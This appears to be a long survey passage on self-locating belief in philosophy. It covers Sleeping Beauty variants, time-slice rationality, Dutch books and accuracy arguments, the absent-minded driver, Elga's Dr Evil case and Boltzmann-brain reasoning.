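Builes's *Time-Slice Rationality and Self-Locating Belief* argues that people who reject norms linking a person's beliefs at different times should be double halfers, not thirders. Builes changes the Sleeping Beauty story so that Beauty wakes on Monday and then goes free. If the coin lands tails, the researchers make a duplicate of her, who wakes on Tuesday in exactly the state Beauty was in on Monday. Builes thinks the only relevant change is that a different person wakes on Tuesday. According to the time-slice view, this shouldn't matter, so both stories should get the same answer.

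Builes imagines a surgeon who replaces some percentage of Beauty's body before Tuesday, to show how odd it would be to treat the two cases differently. Suppose the right answer were 1/3 if Tuesday's person is Beauty and 1/2 if she isn't. If Beauty were 50% sure that they were the same person, her credence in heads would be 5/12. If reading journal articles on personal identity lowered that 50% to 25%, her credence in heads should rise to 11/24. (Builes prints 3/8, which swaps the two answers.) But reading metaphysics shouldn't give anyone information about a coin toss.

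This is a strong reason to treat the two stories alike, but it doesn't favour 1/2 over 1/3. To argue for 1/2, Builes relies partly on an argument about accuracy and partly on what thirding implies in other cases. In one such case, from Hannes Leitgeb, a chance event just after the Big Bang determined whether history happens once or repeats forever. If thirders count everyone with the same experiences, as they count Beauty's wakings, they should be certain that history repeats, however small the chance of that was. They could avoid this by counting only their own wakings, but treating oneself as a special case is incompatible with the time-slice view.

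Builes also answers the usual complaint about double halfing. Elga and Lewis both assumed that Beauty's credence in heads must rise when she learns that it is Monday. A time-slicer can reject that assumption because it links Beauty's beliefs at two times.

Builes and Schwarz both tell Beauty to wake with a credence of 1/2 in heads, but they disagree about her evidence. Builes thinks the evidence itself supports 1/2, because she should take account only of the fact that *someone* has it. Schwarz thinks it supports 1/3, and that her beliefs on Sunday keep her at 1/2. His argument about the evidence doesn't need the assumption that Builes drops, because it concerns a single moment. If her evidence on waking makes heads and tails equally probable given that it is Monday, and the two days equally probable given tails, it gives heads 1/3, as in Elga's argument. To avoid this, Builes has to deny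 that heads and tails are equally probable given that it is Monday, even though the coin may not have been tossed yet. He says that time-slicers needn't try to match their credences to chances, but the time-slice view doesn't rule out doing so. If Hedden's one rational prior defers to future chances and gives Tuesday any probability, a time-slicer's credence in heads will be below 1/2.

### Testing the argument from the dream

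Ackermans tries to reach the same conclusion using only principles that Lewis accepted, by considering what Beauty believes while she is dreaming. Her credence in heads is then 1/2, but this includes some credence that the coin landed heads and it is Tuesday. Being woken rules out that possibility, so her credence in heads falls below 1/2. It falls to 1/3 if the day is independent of the coin and each day is equally likely.

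A halfer could try to stop credence in heads from falling by moving all the probability of heads and Tuesday to heads and Monday. Ackermans has a good reply. Suppose you have no idea which day of June it is, and someone tosses a coin. If it lands heads, you will die in five seconds unless today is June 1. Five seconds later you are alive. By conditionalisation, your credence in heads is now 1/31, but the halfer's move would keep it at 1/2 by shifting all the probability of heads to June 1.

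The claim that the dreaming Beauty gives some credence to heads and Tuesday assumes that the researchers erase her memory of Monday even after heads, as they do in Elga's and Lewis's versions. In Schwarz's version they don't, so a Beauty dreaming on Tuesday after heads would remember Monday. If she remembers nothing since Sunday, she can therefore rule out heads and Tuesday while she is still dreaming, and she learns nothing more when she is woken. Ackermans points this out and adds that many authors have used one version or the other without anyone suggesting that the difference mattered.

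Ackermans argues that Beauty should have the same credence whether or not she dreams, because remembering a dream is no evidence about the coin. A Beauty who doesn't dream could also work out what she would have believed if she had. This argument is hard to reject if credence depends only on evidence, but someone who accepts Schwarz's approach can reject it, because a dream changes how many times Beauty updates from her Sunday beliefs. With the dream, she updates from them twice however the coin lands, and even Ackermans's repaired version of the weighting then leads to 1/3.

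The argument is therefore a bigger problem for Lewis than for Schwarz. Lewis defended 1/2 by saying that waking gives Beauty no relevant evidence, but in the dreaming case it plainly does give her some. Schwarz doesn't need Lewis's claim, but he has to accept that a dream that Beauty knew she would have can change what she should think about the coin.

### Reflection and manipulating one's own beliefs

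Thirders violate Reflection, because on their view Beauty knows on Sunday that her credence in heads will soon be 1/3 but keeps it at 1/2. But Reflection also has exceptions unrelated to Beauty. Hedden gives the examples of a person who expects to get drunk tonight and then overestimate how well they can drive, and a person eating cereal who expects to have forgotten this breakfast in ten years. Neither should adopt the later opinion now. He concludes that the principle should not apply when you expect to be irrational or to have lost evidence. Thirders can use the exception for lost evidence, since Beauty knew the date until she went to sleep and doesn't know it when she wakes.

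Once Beauty is awake, the date bears on the coin, because if it is Tuesday, the coin landed tails. Halfers may say that the date has nothing to do with the coin, but that was true only on Sunday, before she was woken. Lewis's answer also violates Reflection later on Monday. If the researchers tell Beauty the date that evening, she knows on Sunday that her credence in heads will then be 2/3, although it is 1/2 on Sunday. A thirder's credence will be back to 1/2 by then.

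White objects to thirding by changing what Beauty learns. Suppose each attempt to wake her succeeds only with some chance $c$. By the same calculation as for Neal's rule, the fact that she wakes at least once then gives heads a probability of

$$\frac{1}{3-c}$$

This is close to 1/3 when she was unlikely to wake and exactly 1/2 when she was certain to. The thirders' arguments give 1/3 whatever $c$ is. Thirders can reply that Beauty also knows that *today's* attempt succeeded. The chance of that is $c$ at each of the three possible wakings, so knowing it doesn't change their relative probabilities.

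*A challenge for halfers* uses White's style of reasoning against halfers. In its example, Beauty sees the weather when she wakes. If there are ten equally likely kinds of weather, independent from day to day, she learns that she wakes at least once in the kind she sees. A halfer's credence in heads should then be 10/29, or about 0.34, which is close to the thirders' answer, much as expected from Neal's rule.

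Schwarz makes the more troubling charge that matching belief to present evidence lets people manipulate their own beliefs. You find a lump in your neck that could be cancer or a harmless cyst. You arrange for someone to make 100 copies of you, identical except that their lumps are certainly harmless. If you then treat all 101 positions as equally probable, your credence that your own lump is harmless will be at least 100/101, however likely cancer was before. The philosopher Bernhard Salow calls this "intentionally biased inquiry".

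One reply is that you were wrong to arrange the copies, but what you believe afterwards is not at fault. Someone who chooses to have a bad test result erased from their memory has also behaved badly, but we wouldn't expect them to keep believing the result when they no longer have any reason to. Schwarz can answer that the erasure destroys the information, whereas making copies leaves your information intact.

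The charge doesn't favour 1/2 over 1/3. A thirder who hopes for tails can make herself more confident of tails by asking for more wakings after tails. A follower of Lewis who hopes for heads can ask for a thousand wakings after tails and for someone to tell her when it is Monday. When she is told, she will be 99.9% confident of heads. Even a double halfer can lower her credence in heads to 1/3 by having the researchers use rooms of two colours, as in Meacham's case. Only a rule that preserves earlier beliefs prevents this kind of manipulation in general, and it can help only someone who had earlier beliefs.

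### Restarting and starting for the first time

Schwarz gives a case that shows how much the past can matter even when nobody loses evidence. You and your friend Pedro fall asleep, and someone tosses a coin with a 99% chance of heads. After heads, a machine splits Pedro into 99 copies, and you and they wake in a hundred identical rooms. After tails, the machine splits you instead of Pedro. When you wake, you can tell that you aren't Pedro. Heads was 99 times as likely as tails, but tails puts 99 times as many people like you in the rooms, so your evidence supports a probability of 1/2 for heads. Schwarz thinks you should stay 99% confident in heads, because you knew that someone with your memories would wake up like this either way, and nothing you expected to find bears on the coin.

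Suppose a machine makes all hundred agents from scratch. After heads, one has red hair and 99 have black hair, and after tails it is the other way round. One agent sees that it has red hair. It has no earlier credence of 99% to keep, and 1/2 seems clearly right, because its red hair is evidence for tails for the same reason that the red light was when three people were certain to exist. So for Schwarz, a restarted agent and a new one can need different credences even though the calculation from their evidence is the same. Hedden's view allows a difference only if their evidence differs. Builes's rule gives 99% in both cases, which is hard to accept for the new agent.

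Beauty and the agent in Incubator also differ in a way that doesn't involve past beliefs. After heads, Beauty is asleep on Tuesday, so heads and Tuesday is a position that somebody occupies. In Incubator, nobody is in cell 2 after heads. Schwarz makes a similar point about a man called Fred, whom a machine recreates on one moon after heads and on two moons after tails. There is no Fred on the second moon after heads, and Schwarz thinks Fred's evidence arguably supports 1/2, whereas Beauty's supports 1/3. Incubator resembles Fred's case in this respect. The table extends each view to the agent in the dark on that basis:

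| View | Heads, when Beauty wakes | Heads, in the dark in Incubator |
|---|---|---|
| Self-indication rule | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Self-sampling rule, counting only Monday and Tuesday, asleep or awake | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Builes | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Schwarz | 1/2, because of Sunday | 1/2, from the evidence alone |

The second row shows that even a time-slicer can treat the two cases differently, since whether anyone occupies a position isn't a question about personal identity. The row also weakens Builes's claim that replacing Beauty's second waking with a duplicate changes nothing relevant, because the duplicate never exists if the coin lands heads.

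An agent with installed memories may seem to remember a Sunday on which it gave heads 1/2, but not know whether it once held that belief or its maker wrote the memory. A norm linking beliefs over time applies only if the agent really held the earlier belief, and it may have no way to check. An agent that knows it has just started doesn't have this problem, but it can't use Lewis's argument that its credence should still be 1/2 because it has learned nothing relevant since an earlier time. So if 1/2 is right in the dark cell, the reason has to come from the ur-prior.

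## What betting and accuracy arguments show

A newly started agent can consider what it would lose by acting on its credences, even though it can't compare them with earlier ones. Several philosophers have tried to settle the Sleeping Beauty problem by working out whether a credence of 1/2 or 1/3 in heads would lose Beauty money or make her beliefs less accurate.

### Hitchcock's bets

A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that an agent would accept one by one, because each looks favourable by its own credences, but that together lose money whatever happens. If someone can sell you a Dutch book, this is supposed to show that something is wrong with your credences. The philosopher Christopher Hitchcock devised one in 2004 against halfers. It works with stakes like these:

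| Bet | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| On Sunday | −$14 | +$15 |
| At each waking | +$11 | −$9 |
| Total | −$3 | −$3 |

On Sunday, Beauty expects to gain 50 cents from the first bet. If she is a halfer, she expects to gain $1 from the second bet when she wakes. But if the coin lands tails, she makes the second bet twice and loses a total of $18 on it. Across both bets, she loses $3 whether the coin lands heads or tails. A thirder refuses the second bet because she expects to lose about $2.33 on it.

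A Dutch book must not depend on hiding information from the agent. Hitchcock therefore has the bookie sleep and wake on the same schedule as Beauty, so that he never knows more than she does. Halpern's Dutch book against thirders fails this test. Suppose the Sunday bet pays +$16 on heads and −$15 on tails, and a single bet on Monday pays −$19 on heads and +$10 on tails. A thirder who wakes not knowing the day would accept the second bet, and would lose money overall whichever way the coin landed. But if the bookie makes the offer only on Monday, she can infer from it that the day is Monday, so her credence in heads rises to 1/2 and she refuses. If he makes it on Tuesday too, she gains $5 overall when the coin lands tails.

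### What a bet causes and what it indicates

A halfer accepts Hitchcock's second bet only if she considers just the effects of accepting it. If she follows evidential decision theory and is sure she would choose the same way at both wakings, she treats accepting now as evidence that she also accepts at the other waking. She therefore counts a loss of $18 on tails, which gives the bet an expected value of −$3.50, and she turns it down.

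The philosopher Rachael Briggs worked out the general pattern in 2010. Let a bet pay $a$ if the coin landed heads and $b$ at each waking if it landed tails. These are its expected values for four kinds of agent:

| | Credence 1/3 in heads | Credence 1/2 in heads |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | $\frac13(a+2b)$ | $\frac12(a+b)$ |
| Evidential | $\frac13(a+4b)$ | $\frac12(a+2b)$ |

On Sunday, a plan to accept the bet whenever she wakes is worth $\frac12(a+2b)$. The causal thirder and the evidential halfer both accept exactly when this is positive. The causal halfer gives the second waking too little weight, and the evidential thirder gives it too much because she counts it in both her credence and her winnings. The evidential thirder would take the Sunday bet from Halpern's Dutch book and then a bet of −$19 on heads and +$5 on tails at each waking, and would lose $3 or $5 overall. Briggs concluded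 that causal agents should be thirders and evidential agents should be double halfers.

So Hitchcock's Dutch book counts against a combination of a credence and a decision theory, not against the credence alone. The prices that agents would pay for a ticket in Incubator had the same problem. Darren Bradley and Hannes Leitgeb argue that betting odds and credences can differ in cases like Beauty's. Schwarz rejects this view in *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem*, but he also denies that a halfer is irrational just because she is open to a Dutch book.

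Lewis's version of halfing is easier to exploit, because the bookie can wait until Beauty knows it is Monday. *Simple Dutch books versus Sleeping Beauty halfers*, a LessWrong post, describes a Sunday bet that loses her $14 on heads and wins her $16 on tails, followed by a Monday bet that wins her $11 on heads and loses her $19 on tails. By Monday, Lewis's Beauty is 2/3 confident of heads, so she expects to gain $1 from the second bet. Together, the two bets lose her $3 whichever way the coin lands. Evidential decision theory doesn't help her, since the Monday bet happens only once.

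### Betting without a Sunday

Both of these books begin with a bet on Sunday, but an agent in Incubator has no earlier time at which to bet. The same LessWrong post also describes a book that needs no earlier bet, which would work as follows in Incubator. The bookie offers every agent in the dark a bet of +$10 on heads and −$8 on tails. When the lights come on, he offers whoever is in cell 1 a bet of −$11 on heads and +$15 on tails. A causal agent following the compartmentalised rule has a credence of 1/2 in heads both times, so it accepts both.

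| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Agent in cell 1 | −$1 | +$7 |
| Agent in cell 2 | does not exist | −$8 |
| Both together | −$1 | −$1 |

The agents' combined loss is certain, but the agent in cell 1 gains $7 if the coin lands tails. Beauty keeps the winnings from both her wakings, so it makes sense to add them up, but two strangers in separate cells may not share theirs. The combined loss counts as a sure loss for them only if they care about their total winnings, and the set-up of Incubator doesn't specify whether they do.

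Even pooled winnings don't rule out the self-sampling rule for a causal agent that has just started. Under that rule, its credence in heads is 1/2 in the dark and 2/3 after it sees a 1. Someone who follows the self-indication rule but thinks the coin had a 2/3 chance of landing heads would have the same credences. That person isn't open to a Dutch book, because a mistaken opinion about a coin needn't lead to a *sure* loss. With a fair coin, the agents would still do worse on average than they could. But this counts against the rule only if we judge the agents by the coin's chances and by their total winnings, and people who follow the self-sampling rule needn't accept total winnings as a standard.

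### When winnings are a poor guide

A bet pays the same whatever else Beauty does. James Shaw designed a game in which her payment can depend on her other choices, and it seems to favour halfers. Beauty wakes once after heads and four times after tails, and presses Left or Right each time. After heads, Left pays $400 and Right pays $200. After tails, she gets one payment for all four presses, which is $100 if she always presses Left and $200 if she always presses Right. If she presses a mixture, she gets $200 if she pressed Left on Monday and $100 if she pressed Right. Always pressing Left is worth $250 on average, and always pressing Right is worth $200. But a thirder who uses causal decision theory expects to gain $20 by pressing Right now, whether she presses Left or Right on all the other days, so she always presses Right. A halfer who uses the same theory presses Left.

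Conitzer (2015), in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, answers with a game that has no coin toss. Beauty always wakes three times and presses Left or Right each time. She gets $200 if she never presses Right, $300 if she presses it once, nothing if she presses it twice, and $100 if she presses it three times. Suppose she is sure that she makes the same choice on both of the other days. Pressing Right now then raises her payment from $200 to $300 if that choice is Left, and from nothing to $100 if it is Right. A causal agent therefore presses Right every time and gets $100, although always pressing Left would have paid $200. Nobody disputes what she should believe about which day it is, so her credences can't be at fault.

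In another version, a false belief makes her earn more on average. There is a 99% chance that she plays this game and a 1% chance that she instead gets $100 for each press of Left. With the correct credences, she always presses Right and earns an average of $99. If her two credences were swapped, she would always press Left and earn an average of $201.

Conitzer therefore restricts the test to *additive games*, in which Beauty's choices don't affect how often she wakes or what she later knows, and the value of each choice doesn't depend on her other choices. He proves that a causal thirder always gets the highest expected total in an additive game, and that a causal halfer sometimes doesn't. The proof works because the expected total is the sum of the payoffs at each waking, weighted by the chance of the coin result that leads to it, and a thirder's credences in wakings she can't tell apart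 are proportional to those chances. A halfer divides the chance of tails between two wakings, so she gives each too little weight. For example, suppose Left pays $3 at a heads waking, Right pays $2 at a tails waking, and neither pays anything otherwise. A causal halfer expects $1.50 from Left and $1 from Right, so she presses Left. But always pressing Right would earn an average of $2 over the experiment, compared with $1.50 for always pressing Left.

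Evidential halfing doesn't work in every additive game either. In another of Conitzer's examples, a three-sided coin lands on heads, tails or its edge with equal probability. Beauty wakes once in a red room after heads, once in a blue room after tails, and once in each after edge. At each waking she chooses Left, which pays $3 if the coin landed heads or tails, or Right, which pays $2 if it landed on its edge. Always choosing Left is worth $2 on average, and always choosing Right about $1.33. In the red room, thirders and double halfers agree that heads and edge each have a probability of 1/2. An evidential agent thinks that if she chooses Right here, she would also choose Right in the blue room, since the situations are symmetrical. She therefore expects $2 from Right and $1.50 from Left, and chooses Right.

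*Simple Dutch books* reports that a 2024 draft by Caspar Oesterheld and Conitzer avoids this by assuming that a choice in one situation is no evidence about choices in a different one. Evidential double halfing is then compatible with the best plan. The post still argues for causal thirding, partly because this assumption is strong. It seems odd that an evidential agent's choice would be evidence about its choices in identical situations but not about its choices in a mirror image of that situation.

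Conitzer thinks his theorem somewhat supports thirding but doesn't settle the matter. A halfer can reply that once Beauty is awake, she should maximise what she now expects to gain, not what she would have expected on Sunday. Conitzer also considers a Beauty who cares only about the immediate future and gets chocolate as soon as she chooses. Her other wakings don't matter to her, so her choices should reveal her beliefs. But for the same reason, it's hard to construct an example with her that is more informative than asking directly what she should believe.

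### The absent-minded driver

In additive games, the agent's choices don't affect how many positions it might occupy, but in Piccione and Rubinstein's *absent-minded driver* problem they do. A driver will come to two exits that look the same, and at the second he won't remember having passed the first. Leaving at the first exit is worth 0, leaving at the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. Arbital's *Absent-Minded Driver dilemma* points out that only his poor memory links the two decisions.

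If he can't randomise, his best plan is to keep driving, which is worth 1. But Piccione and Rubinstein, quoted in *Paradox of the absentminded driver*, observed that he seems to have a reason to abandon this plan once he reaches an exit. He thinks he is equally likely to be at either exit, so leaving now has an expected value of 2. He therefore wants to change his plan, although he has learned nothing new and his preferences haven't changed.

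He can do better by randomising. If he continues with probability $p$ at each exit, the plan is worth

$$4p(1-p)+p^2=4p-3p^2$$

This has a maximum of 4/3, at $p=2/3$. Whether the driver will still endorse the plan at an exit depends on his credences and on what he thinks he is choosing. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) gives the thirder's formula, which divides the probability of reaching a position by the expected number of visits to all positions that seem the same. The driver is certain to reach the first exit and reaches the second with probability 2/3, so his credences are 3/5 and 2/5.

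Suppose he treats his choice as affecting only the exit in front of him and expects to follow the plan at the other. If he is at the first exit, continuing is worth 2, because he will then leave at the second with probability 1/3 and pass it with probability 2/3. If he is at the second, continuing is worth 1. The two options therefore have the same expected value:

$$\text{continue: } \tfrac35\times2+\tfrac25\times1=\tfrac85 \qquad \text{leave: } \tfrac35\times0+\tfrac25\times4=\tfrac85$$

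The driver has no reason to depart from the plan. Aumann, Hart and Perry likewise conclude in *The Absent-Minded Driver* that he reasons differently when planning and when acting, but without inconsistency.

Other combinations fare as they did with Beauty's bets. A causal halfer divides the probability of each route equally between the exits on it, which gives a probability of 2/3 to being at the first exit. Continuing then seems better than leaving, with an expected payoff of 5/3 against 4/3, so he abandons the best plan. If the driver keeps the thirder's 3/5 for the first exit but thinks he is choosing one value of $p$ for both exits, he wants to lower $p$ to 1/3. An evidential double halfer endorses the best plan, $p = 2/3$. Every route passes an exit, so finding himself at one rules out no route, and he evaluates a plan as he would have before setting out.

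The causal thirder's success isn't a coincidence. For any plan $p$, the amount by which he prefers continuing to leaving is

$$\frac{4-6p}{1+p}$$

The numerator is the rate at which the plan's value in advance rises as $p$ increases, and the denominator is the expected number of exits he reaches. So if the best plan involves randomising, he must be indifferent between his options when he follows it. A result from LessWrong extends this to a wide range of problems in which agents forget their earlier choices. If a plan is best in advance, a causal agent using the self-indication rule can endorse it throughout. *Simple Dutch books* notes that Piccione and Rubinstein proved a similar result in 1997.

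The reverse isn't true, as *CDT EDT UDT* shows by changing the driver's payoffs to 1 for the first exit, 0 for the second and 2 for driving past both. Always continuing is now the best plan. But a driver who plans always to leave is certain that he is at the first exit, and he expects that if he drove on, he would leave at the second and get 0, so he sticks to his plan. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* calls such a plan *ratifiable*, meaning that it is causally best for an agent that expects to follow it. So causal thirding is compatible with the best plan but doesn't always lead to it, and an agent that wants the best plan still has to compare whole plans.

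### Whose loss is it?

On the time-slice view, a loss spread over several moments may not show that anyone was irrational. Anthony DiGiovanni argues that a person at two times is in effect two decision-makers, who mostly share values but have different evidence. The later one chooses only the later act, and should choose whatever is best given what they know then. If the two acts together guarantee a loss, neither decision-maker fully controlled the result.

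The earlier self should still prevent the loss if possible, by binding the later self or by refusing an offer that will lead to the loss. In Hitchcock's Dutch book, refusing the Sunday bet doesn't help. If Beauty refuses it but accepts the later bets, she loses $3.50 on average instead of $3. She would need some way to stop herself from betting when she wakes, and intending not to bet isn't enough.

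This reply blocks the inference from a sure loss to an irrational credence. Beauty's position is still uncomfortable, though, because as a causal halfer she can work out on waking that her way of betting loses money on average. She accepts the bets anyway because she can't affect what she does at the other waking, just as the causal agent in Conitzer's game without a coin keeps pressing Right.

DiGiovanni also objects to using sure losses to defend views about self-locating belief when the agent had no earlier self who would have wanted to bind its later choices. Incubator is such a case. We can still ask which plan someone would have chosen for the agents beforehand, but as with Armstrong's ticket prices, the answer depends on what that person valued.

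### Total and average inaccuracy

Accuracy arguments leave money out and score credences by how far they are from the truth. Builes uses the *Brier score*, which is the squared difference between a credence and 1 if the claim is true, or 0 if it is false. If Beauty's credence in heads is $h$, her score at a waking is $(1-h)^2$ after heads and $h^2$ after tails, and lower scores are better. After tails she has two wakings, so we have to decide how to combine their scores. If we add them, her expected inaccuracy is

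$$\tfrac12(1-h)^2+\tfrac12\times2h^2$$

which is lowest when $h=1/3$. If we average them, it is

$$\tfrac12(1-h)^2+\tfrac12h^2$$

which is lowest when $h=1/2$. Once Beauty knows it is Monday, she has only one possible position in each world, and both methods give 1/2. Averaging therefore supports double halfing, not Lewis's view.

Briggs matches these methods to the two decision theories. Causal agents should count each waking fully and minimise total inaccuracy, because an accurate belief at one waking doesn't cause an accurate belief at the other. It is a sign of one, however, so evidential agents should minimise average inaccuracy to avoid counting the same success twice. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew, whom Builes quotes, knows of no argument for preferring one method and finds it hard to imagine one.

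Builes thinks the time-slice view gives a reason not to minimise total inaccuracy. In his variant, a duplicate wakes on Tuesday in Beauty's place. If Beauty minimises her *own* total inaccuracy, her credence should be 1/2 in the variant, because she wakes only once either way, but 1/3 in the original story. Her credence would then depend on personal identity, which the time-slice view rules out. But this objection applies only to totals that cover only one person. A time-slicer could add up the inaccuracy of everyone with the same evidence and would get 1/3 in both stories.

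Builes also argues that a time-slicer should care only about the accuracy of her present moment, and that her best estimate of that accuracy is the average across the moments she might be in. He compares this to choosing between societies without knowing which member you will be. If you care only about yourself, you will prefer a society of two people with 25 units of wellbeing each to one of three people with 10, 20 and 30, because its average is higher. But the comparison assumes that you are certain to be a member of whichever society is actual, and that the societies' sizes are no evidence about which one is actual. A thirder would reject the second assumption in Beauty's case.

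We can see the problem by calculating the expected inaccuracy of the present moment directly. Let $c$ be the probability that this moment is a heads waking. The expected inaccuracy is

$$c(1-h)^2+(1-c)h^2$$

which is lowest when $h=c$. If Beauty's three possible positions have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, her best credence in heads is 1/2. If they have 1/3 each, it is 1/3. So the score only returns the probability that went into it, and the same is true of choices made for immediate chocolate. To get a definite answer from the coin's chance alone, we have to add or average over wakings, and that choice already favours 1/3 or 1/2. Betting and accuracy arguments can therefore show that a credence fits badly with a decision theory or a goal, but an agent in the dark that cares only about its own present accuracy can't use them to find its starting credence.

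## Whether a starting agent may trust its own evidence

The agents in Incubator are right about the coin and the machine, and the only thing they don't know is their cell numbers. But an agent might have a duplicate whose memories are false. If it can't tell which of the two it is, it can't tell whether its memories are true, so the more likely it thinks it is the duplicate, the less it should trust them.

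### Dr Evil and his duplicate

In *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, Elga imagines Dr Evil in an impregnable battlestation on the moon, about to destroy the Earth. The Philosophy Defense Force, which never lies, sends him a message saying that it has built a replica of the battlestation in its laboratory and put a duplicate of him inside. The duplicate, Dup, has exactly the same experiences as Dr Evil, including reading this message. If Dup surrenders within ten minutes, the Force will treat him well. Otherwise it will torture him.

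Dr Evil could ignore the message if he were certain that he was Dr Evil, since he doesn't care what happens to a duplicate. But Elga holds that centres in the same world deserve equal credence if the agents there can't tell them apart. Dr Evil should therefore be 50% confident that he is Dup, and should surrender if he fears torture more than he wants to destroy the Earth.

Dr Evil remembers growing up as a young evil mastermind, and people should normally trust their memories. Elga replies that Dr Evil can still trust his memories as a record of what happened to Dr Evil, provided he thinks the Force can copy memories but not invent them, but he can't be sure that he is the person those things happened to. Elga draws on a case from Stalnaker about a man called O'Leary, who is locked in the trunk of his car. O'Leary wakes at 1:00 and again at 2:00, by which time he has forgotten the first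 waking. Remembering no earlier waking gives him no reason to think it is 1:00, because he would remember none at 2:00 either.

Elga argued for equal credence using a case with Al, his duplicate and a biased coin, and Adlam rejected one step of the argument. Weatherson (2005) objects in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?* that principles like Elga's usually confuse uncertainty with risk. A gambler at a fair roulette wheel faces risk because the probabilities are known. Dr Evil may instead face uncertainty, with no probability of being Dup.

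Elga is uneasy about his conclusion for another reason. Dr Evil could have protected himself by filling his battlestation with brains in vats that share his state of mind and will be tortured if they surrender. With a hundred such brains, he would be 1/102 confident that he was Dup and 100/102 confident that he was one of the brains, so he should refuse to surrender. The Force could respond by creating thousands of brains that will be tortured if they refuse, and Dr Evil could then create millions more of his own.

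The principle applies only within a single world. Elga thinks we may dismiss the hypothesis that nothing exists except one deluded brain. If that were true, most of our beliefs about the world would be false. He contrasts this with a story by the philosopher Hartry Field, in which a maintenance man dusting some brains in vats notices that their experiences all come from a program called "maintenance man dusts brains in vats". The man already believes that these brains exist, so if he were one of them, he would be wrong only about his own place in the world. Elga thinks we may start out biased against the lone-brain hypothesis but not against this one. If there are enough of these brains, the maintenance man should be confident that he is one.

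### When a theory makes most of your duplicates deceived

Some theories in cosmology imply that everyone is in the maintenance man's position. As Azhar and colleagues explain, the standard model of the universe predicts that it will keep expanding until it is nearly empty, at a temperature just above absolute zero. Random fluctuations will then very occasionally assemble a Boltzmann brain. The chance of this in any one place is tiny, but if the universe lasts long enough, Boltzmann brains will vastly outnumber ordinary observers, even among observers who believe exactly what you now believe.

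Suppose a theory $T$ implies that only a fraction $q$ of the observers with your evidence are ordinary. By indifference,

$$P(T \text{ and I am ordinary}) = q \times P(T)$$

If $q$ is one in a billion, your confidence that the theory is true and you are an ordinary person with good evidence for it can be at most one in a billion. Dogramaci and colleagues conclude that you must either doubt the theory, however well it does by normal scientific standards, or believe that you are massively deceived. If you believe you are deceived, you needn't think you are a Boltzmann brain, because you might instead be a lunatic in a universe that contains no copies of you.

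Several writers, including the physicist Sean Carroll, have thought that you can't hold a stable opinion about whether you are a Boltzmann brain if your evidence supports a theory on which you probably are one. If you decide that you are, your evidence is just a random arrangement of atoms and gives you no reason to believe the theory. If you decide that you aren't, you can trust your evidence, which supports the theory that you probably are. Carroll calls such theories *cognitively unstable*.

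In *Boltzmann brains and cognitive instability*, Elga (2025) argues that the instability is an illusion. He describes someone who swallows a pill from what they think is a bottle of aspirin, then reads on the label that the pills are Labelscramble, a drug that makes people hallucinate random drug descriptions on pill bottles. If they trust the label, they must conclude that they have taken a drug that makes labels untrustworthy, but if they don't, they seem to have no reason to think they took it.

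This circle disappears once you ask how probable it was, on each hypothesis, that you would seem to see this label. The answer depends on the details:

- You might have been certain beforehand that you could see these words only if you had taken Labelscramble. You should then be certain that you took it. Your eyes are unreliable, but what they seem to show happens to be correct.
- There might be twenty equally probable mishaps, such as a different drug, a mislabelled bottle or failing eyesight, each as likely as the others to make you see these words. You should then be confident that something is wrong, but only about 1/20 confident that you took Labelscramble.
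- Labelscramble might make people see a hundred random characters, while a mislabelled bottle always has the label of a real drug. Seeing a readable label is then almost conclusive evidence that you didn't take Labelscramble.

Elga applies the same method to Boltzmann brains. Their possible experiences are probably far more varied than those of humans, and most are chaotic. Your coherent experience may therefore be much more probable if you are a human in a small universe than if you are a Boltzmann brain in a large one. In that case, someone who accepts indifference should conclude that the universe is small, despite the cosmological evidence that it is large. If that evidence is too strong for a small universe to be believable, other explanations, such as madness or an elaborate conspiracy, also become more probable, and being a Boltzmann brain is just one of many possibilities. None of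 these conclusions undermines itself, but they still require you to give up either the theory or your trust in yourself.

Dorr and Arntzenius (2016), in *Self-locating Priors and Cosmological Measures*, also treat ordinary experience as evidence against Boltzmann brains. They propose a rule for priors that applies if the total length of all observers' lives is finite. If $H$ describes what the world is like, the prior probability that you have some property $F$, given $H$, should be

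$$C(\text{I am } F \mid H)=\text{expected share of observers' time spent being } F$$

Nearly all Boltzmann brains spend their short lives having unpleasant and disordered experiences. So if you are sitting in a comfortable room with a cup of tea, your experience is strong evidence for a theory that prevents such brains from forming. That theory might have a lower prior if it needs an extra mechanism with no other use, but the prior would have to be enormously lower to outweigh this evidence.

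This result depends on the self-sampling rule, which Dorr and Arntzenius's principle makes more precise by counting time instead of people. Elga notes that his model also assumes something like the self-sampling rule. Suppose two worlds are equally probable beforehand. The small one has $10^{10}$ centres, only one of which has your evidence. The large one has $10^{18}$ centres, almost all of them Boltzmann brains, and a million of these have your evidence. The self-sampling rule favours the small world by 100 to 1, while the self-indication rule favours the large one by a million to one. So if you use the self-indication rule to compare theories, having coherent experience won't stop you from concluding that you are a Boltzmann brain.

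### The case for indifference

Azhar and colleagues defend indifference by counting how many observers reach correct conclusions. Hartle and Srednicki had objected that we shouldn't reason as though someone picked us at random from a population, because nobody did. They call such reasoning a *selection fallacy*. Adlam made much the same objection about duplicates.

In reply, Azhar and colleagues give each of the five clones mentioned earlier two numbers from 1 to 5. One is the clone's place in the order of creation, and the other comes from a fair random draw. Each clone can bet on either number, winning $10 for a correct guess and losing $1 for a wrong one. The experimenters then make five clones of every clone and offer the same bets again, and so on for a hundred rounds. If all the clones make the same guess in each round, 99.77% of them will finish ahead, whichever number they bet on.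 Clones shown both lists of results without labels couldn't tell which was which. Azhar and colleagues see no reason to allow probabilities for one number but not the other.

The same reasoning applies to experiments. If every observer in a known universe assumes she is typical of those who share her beliefs, the expected fraction who draw correct conclusions from their measurements is as large as possible.

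The clones are a good answer to the objection that indifference needs a random process. But maximising the fraction of correct observers gives an odd result when most observers are Boltzmann brains. If everyone with your evidence concludes that they are a Boltzmann brain, nearly all will be right, but the few who are wrong will be the only ones whose evidence was reliable. Someone who cares about what ordinary observers believe would not choose this policy.

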